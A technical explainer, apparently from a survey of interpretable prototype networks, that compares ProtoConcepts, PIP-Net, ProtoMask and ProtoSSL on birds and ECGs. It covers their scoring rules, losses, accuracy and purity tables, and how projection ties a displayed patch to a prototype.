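*This Looks Like Those* introduced ProtoConcepts, which shows several patches for each prototype so readers can look for what the patches have in common, such as a colour, a texture or a shape. Chaofan Chen and Cynthia Rudin were among its four developers.

A prototype in ProtoConcepts is a ball with a centre $c_j$ and a size $r_j$, and the network learns both. For networks that use ProtoPNet's score, the new score is

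$$\max_{\tilde z}\ \min\left(\log\frac{\|\tilde z - c_j\|_2^2+1}{\|\tilde z - c_j\|_2^2+\epsilon},\ \log\frac{r_j+1}{r_j+\epsilon}\right)$$

The second logarithm caps the score, so all patches inside the ball score the same. With $r_j = 0.05$ and $\epsilon = 0.0001$, patches at squared distances of 0.01 and 0.04 from the centre would score 4.61 and 3.26 in ProtoPNet, but here both score 3.04. A patch at 0.32 lies outside the ball and scores 1.42 in either network. The flat score inside the ball would give no gradient, so during training the network computes the gradient as though there were no cap.

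Two loss terms shape the balls. One penalises large balls. The other replaces ProtoPNet's cluster cost and pulls the $k$ nearest prototypes of the right species towards each training photograph, not just the nearest. The ProtoPNet version uses $k = 10$, so every photograph pulls all ten prototypes of its species, whereas the original objective could leave some prototypes without a pull.

After stage one, ProtoConcepts skips projection. It displays the training patches that fall inside each ball, removes the few balls that contain none, and fits the last layer as usual. Its developers added balls to ProtoPNet, TesNet and ProtoPool, tested them on cropped bird images, and reported test accuracy similar to that of the unmodified networks. The ProtoPNet version starts with the usual ten prototypes per species.

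The displayed patches are real, and each gets the highest score the prototype can give. But the centre of the ball may not match any patch, and the score of a patch outside the ball depends on its distance to that centre. A reader who compares a new bird with the displayed patches is therefore comparing it with points around the centre rather than the centre itself. The mismatch is smaller when the ball is smaller, so the penalty on the ball's size also helps to reduce it.

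### PIP-Net: prototypes without stored vectors

*PIP-Net*, by Meike Nauta and Christin Seifert, two of ProtoTree's developers, and two colleagues, addresses a problem that showing more pictures for each prototype would reveal but not solve. In the paper's clip-art scenes, the class is "happy" if there is a sun or a dog. The cluster cost can lead a network to give suns and dogs nearly the same vector, so that one prototype covers both. Projection would then set that prototype equal to the vector of, say, a sun, and a reader of the explanation would not suspect that dogs count too.

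PIP-Net drops the class-wise clustering and the prototype vectors. Each channel of its feature map is a prototype, so it has 768 prototypes with a ConvNeXt backbone and 2,048 with ResNet-50. At each cell, a softmax over the channels produces shares that add up to 1 and measure how strongly the cell belongs to each prototype. A prototype's presence score for the image is its largest share over all cells. For each class, the last layer multiplies the presence scores by nonnegative weights and adds up the products.

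Since no class label tells the network which patches belong together, PIP-Net learns this from altered copies of the same image. It changes an image in two ways that a person would still regard as the same picture, and compares the two vectors $z'$ and $z''$ of each matching cell:

$$L_A = -\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\log\left(z'_{h,w}\cdot z''_{h,w}\right)$$

Here $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the feature map. If one copy gives a cell the shares (0.9, 0.1, 0) and the other gives it (0.8, 0.2, 0), the dot product is 0.74 and the cell's loss is 0.30. The loss reaches 0 only when both copies assign the cell entirely to the same prototype. Assigning every cell of every image to one prototype would also make the loss 0, so a second term requires each prototype to appear somewhere in every mini-batch. The network trains for ten epochs with these two terms alone, then for 60 more with a classification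 loss added.

PIP-Net stores no prototype vectors, so it has no projection step. It shows each prototype as the training patches that score highest in that prototype's channel, usually ten of them. Nauta and her colleagues measured how often those ten show the same body part, such as an eye or a wing, and call the result purity. The purity figures below come from test images. The accuracies for ProtoPNet, ProtoTree, ProtoPShare and ProtoPool come from earlier publications and were obtained with various backbones.

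| Network | Prototypes | Accuracy on birds (%) | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 2,000 | 79.2 | 0.46 |
| ProtoPShare | 400 | 74.7 | 0.43 |
| ProtoPool | 202 | 85.5 | 0.36 |
| ProtoTree | 202 | 82.2 | 0.14 |
| PIP-Net, ResNet-50 | 731 | 82.0 | 0.65 |
| PIP-Net, ConvNeXt | 495 | 84.3 | 0.93 |

Among the four older networks, those with fewer prototypes have lower purity. This fits the sun-or-dog argument, because when a network has few prototypes, each one is more likely to cover several things. PIP-Net does not follow this pattern. For one bird photograph, about ten of its prototypes are relevant to any species and about four to the predicted one.

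PIP-Net's lead in purity depends heavily on the backbone. With ResNet-50, which is the closer comparison with the older networks, the gap to ProtoPNet is 0.19 instead of 0.47. Training on altered copies does not explain the lead alone, because the ResNet version had a purity of only 0.29 after the label-free epochs, before any classification loss. PIP-Net also divides the photograph into a grid of 26 by 26 or 28 by 28 cells instead of 7 by 7, which makes it easier to place a small box on the right part. Purity is an imperfect measure, since a prototype for anything bright blue scores low although a person would understand it at once.

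Because PIP-Net has no negative weights and omits softmax when it classifies, it can also give every class a score near zero. When trained on 37 breeds of cat and dog, with thresholds set to accept 95 per cent of pet photographs, it accepted only 0.9 per cent of car photographs and 12.9 per cent of bird photographs.

### ProtoMask: one prototype, one cut-out

ProtoConcepts and PIP-Net still draw their boxes around cells whose vectors may depend on the whole photograph. *ProtoMask* (Meinert, Schlinge and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by dividing the photograph before it enters the network. SAM2, a general-purpose segmentation model, outlines the regions of the image. ProtoMask then crops the photograph to the rectangle around each region and runs each crop through the backbone separately. A bird photograph yields 11 views, each of which becomes a single vector, so a prototype's best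 match comes from 11 vectors instead of 49 cells.

The rest follows ProtoPNet, with ten prototypes per species, the logarithmic score, the cluster and separation costs, and a loss term that discourages duplicate prototypes. Projection sets each prototype equal to the vector of the nearest view from its own species. Pixels outside that view could not influence the vector, so the crop is an exact boundary of the evidence, unlike an enlarged activation map. The reader still needs a heat map to see which pixels inside the crop mattered most.

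Meinert and colleagues trained all the networks with the same routine on ResNet-50 with ImageNet weights. They expected this to lower accuracy, and it did, so the figures are useful only for comparing the networks with one another. All the figures are for uncropped bird images, because ProtoMask doesn't use the dataset's bounding boxes. The last column gives the consistency score for body parts as a percentage.

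| Network | Prototypes | Accuracy (%) | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 2,000 | 63.5 | 63.9 |
| ProtoPool | 205 | 67.2 | 54.5 |
| PIP-Net | 575 | 71.8 | 45.6 |
| ProtoMask with SAM2 | 2,000 | 73.0 | 6.1 |
| ProtoMask with SLIT | 2,000 | 60.1 | 6.0 |

With SAM2, ProtoMask was almost ten points more accurate than ProtoPNet here, but with SLIT, another segmentation method, it was less accurate than all the others. The SAM2 version was the most accurate network in the study on dogs, at 79.4 per cent. On cars it reached 80.8 per cent, about five points behind PIP-Net.

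The low consistency is a serious weakness. The segmentation models don't cut two birds of one species into the same parts. Meinert and colleagues tuned the models' settings to make the parts match, but still found matching regions in fewer than one in ten cases. The prototypes ended up as large regions that cover much of the bird, and several prototypes often had the same view. ProtoMask is therefore closer to the 2017 network, which compared whole images, but it removes much of the background first.

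In the same table, ProtoPNet marks body parts more consistently than PIP-Net, a less favorable result for PIP-Net than the one in its own paper. Meinert and colleagues gave PIP-Net a 7 by 7 grid instead of its usual fine one, so the test doesn't refute the earlier purity result, but it suggests that the grid accounts for part of it.

### ProtoSSL: prototypes first, labels later

All the networks described so far learn their prototypes for one set of classes. In May 2026, Song and colleagues proposed learning a bank of prototypes without labels and assigning them to classes afterwards. They worked mainly with electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Raw ECGs are plentiful, but diagnoses for them are scarce.

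ProtoSSL first trains a network and 1,000 prototypes on unlabelled ECGs, before any new task. It computes a list of 1,000 similarity scores for each recording, one per prototype. The loss makes these lists similar for two recordings of the same patient and different for recordings of different patients. Another loss term keeps the prototypes spread out.

1. For every prototype and diagnosis, compute the prototype's average score on patients with the diagnosis, subtract its average on patients without it, and divide by the typical spread of the scores.
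2. Give each diagnosis 14 prototypes so that the sum of these values is as large as possible and no prototype serves twice.
3. If desired, fine-tune the network and the assigned prototypes with ProtoPNet-style losses.
4. Project each prototype onto the most similar part of a training recording with its diagnosis.
5. Fit a logistic regression to the scores of the projected prototypes.

Optimising the whole assignment matters because the same prototype can be the best match for two diagnoses. Suppose prototype 1 has values of 2.0 for diagnosis A and 1.8 for B, and prototype 2 has 1.5 for A and 0.2 for B. Giving prototype 1 to A leaves B with 0.2, for a total of 2.2. Giving prototype 2 to A and prototype 1 to B makes 3.3. However, the 71 labels in the data set PTB-XL need 994 of the 1,000 prototypes, so the method has to use almost all of them, even those only weakly linked to any label.

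Step 5 drops ProtoPNet's starting weights of 1 and −0.5 and the penalty it applies only to off-class weights. Song and colleagues report that positive links still drive the predictions. The starting weights are not needed at this point because fitting the last layer is a convex problem. In ProtoPNet's stage one, those weights tie each prototype to its species, which ProtoSSL does through the assignment instead.

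The standard procedure in the comparison trains a ProtoPNet-style network, which learns its prototypes from each data set's labels. The figures are AUROCs averaged over the labels.

| ECG data set | Standard procedure | ProtoSSL, not fine-tuned | ProtoSSL, fine-tuned | Prototypes pretrained with labels, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoNext | 0.805 | 0.810 | 0.819 | 0.782 |
| MIMIC-IV-ECG | 0.805 | 0.806 | 0.813 | 0.788 |
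| ZZU pECG | 0.790 | 0.776 | 0.815 | 0.751 |
| PTB-XL | 0.900 | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.899 |
| CinC Georgia | 0.862 | 0.845 | 0.883 | 0.858 |
| CODE-15% | 0.962 | 0.949 | 0.966 | 0.960 |

Fine-tuned ProtoSSL performs best on all six data sets, by 0.004 to 0.025. Without fine-tuning, it is slightly ahead of the standard procedure on two and behind on four, but it needs only seconds of computing for a new task. Prototypes pretrained with labels (last column) transfer worse than those pretrained without, so pretraining alone doesn't produce the gain. ProtoSSL's advantage is largest when there are only a few hundred labelled recordings.

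The results on sound recordings are less favourable. In recognising emotions from speech, fine-tuned ProtoSSL was 59.1 per cent accurate, against 60.6 for the standard procedure. In recognising city noises, ProtoSSL reached 82.0 per cent, compared with 75.6 for the standard procedure and 84.0 for prototypes pretrained with labels. Song and colleagues didn't test ProtoSSL on photographs. Bird species differ in small markings, which a method that never sees the labels might not pick out.

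They also asked seven final-year medical students to judge 20 ECGs that both networks had classified correctly. The students rated 91.4 per cent of the ProtoSSL prototypes as good examples of the diagnosis, against 66.4 per cent for the standard procedure. For the match between prototype and patient, the figures were 82.9 and 67.9 per cent. The reported p-value of 0.0156 is the smallest this test can give with seven people, so all seven favoured ProtoSSL. The ProtoSSL version the students judged had not been fine-tuned and was the less accurate network on that data set. Labels may push prototypes towards features that separate the classes, which are not necessarily those a clinician would call typical.

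### What projection supplies

Projection guarantees that the image patch shown beside a score corresponds to the vector that produced the score. ProtoPShare, ProtoTree, ProtoPool, ProtoMask and ProtoSSL keep this guarantee but differ in which images can supply the patch. ProtoMask and ProtoSSL follow ProtoPNet in requiring a patch from the prototype's own class. ProtoPool allows a patch from any species that uses the prototype, ProtoPShare keeps the patch of whichever prototype survives a merge, and ProtoTree allows a patch from any bird. The wider the choice, the less the patch can serve as a typical example of the species the network predicts.

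ProtoConcepts and PIP-Net don't use projection, so they connect prototypes to images in other ways. ProtoConcepts relies on the ball, which has to contain training patches and stay small. PIP-Net relies on its training losses to make each channel respond to one kind of patch, and a reader has to trust that the ten highest-scoring patches represent the rest. If the losses fail to do this, a reader can't tell from the network's arithmetic.

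However, projection does not stop a prototype from covering both the sun and the dog, and it hides the mixture by displaying only one of them. ProtoConcepts and PIP-Net display several patches for each prototype, which would probably reveal the mixture. A projected network can also do this by listing the training patches nearest to each prototype, as Chen and colleagues did when they examined ProtoPNet's latent space.
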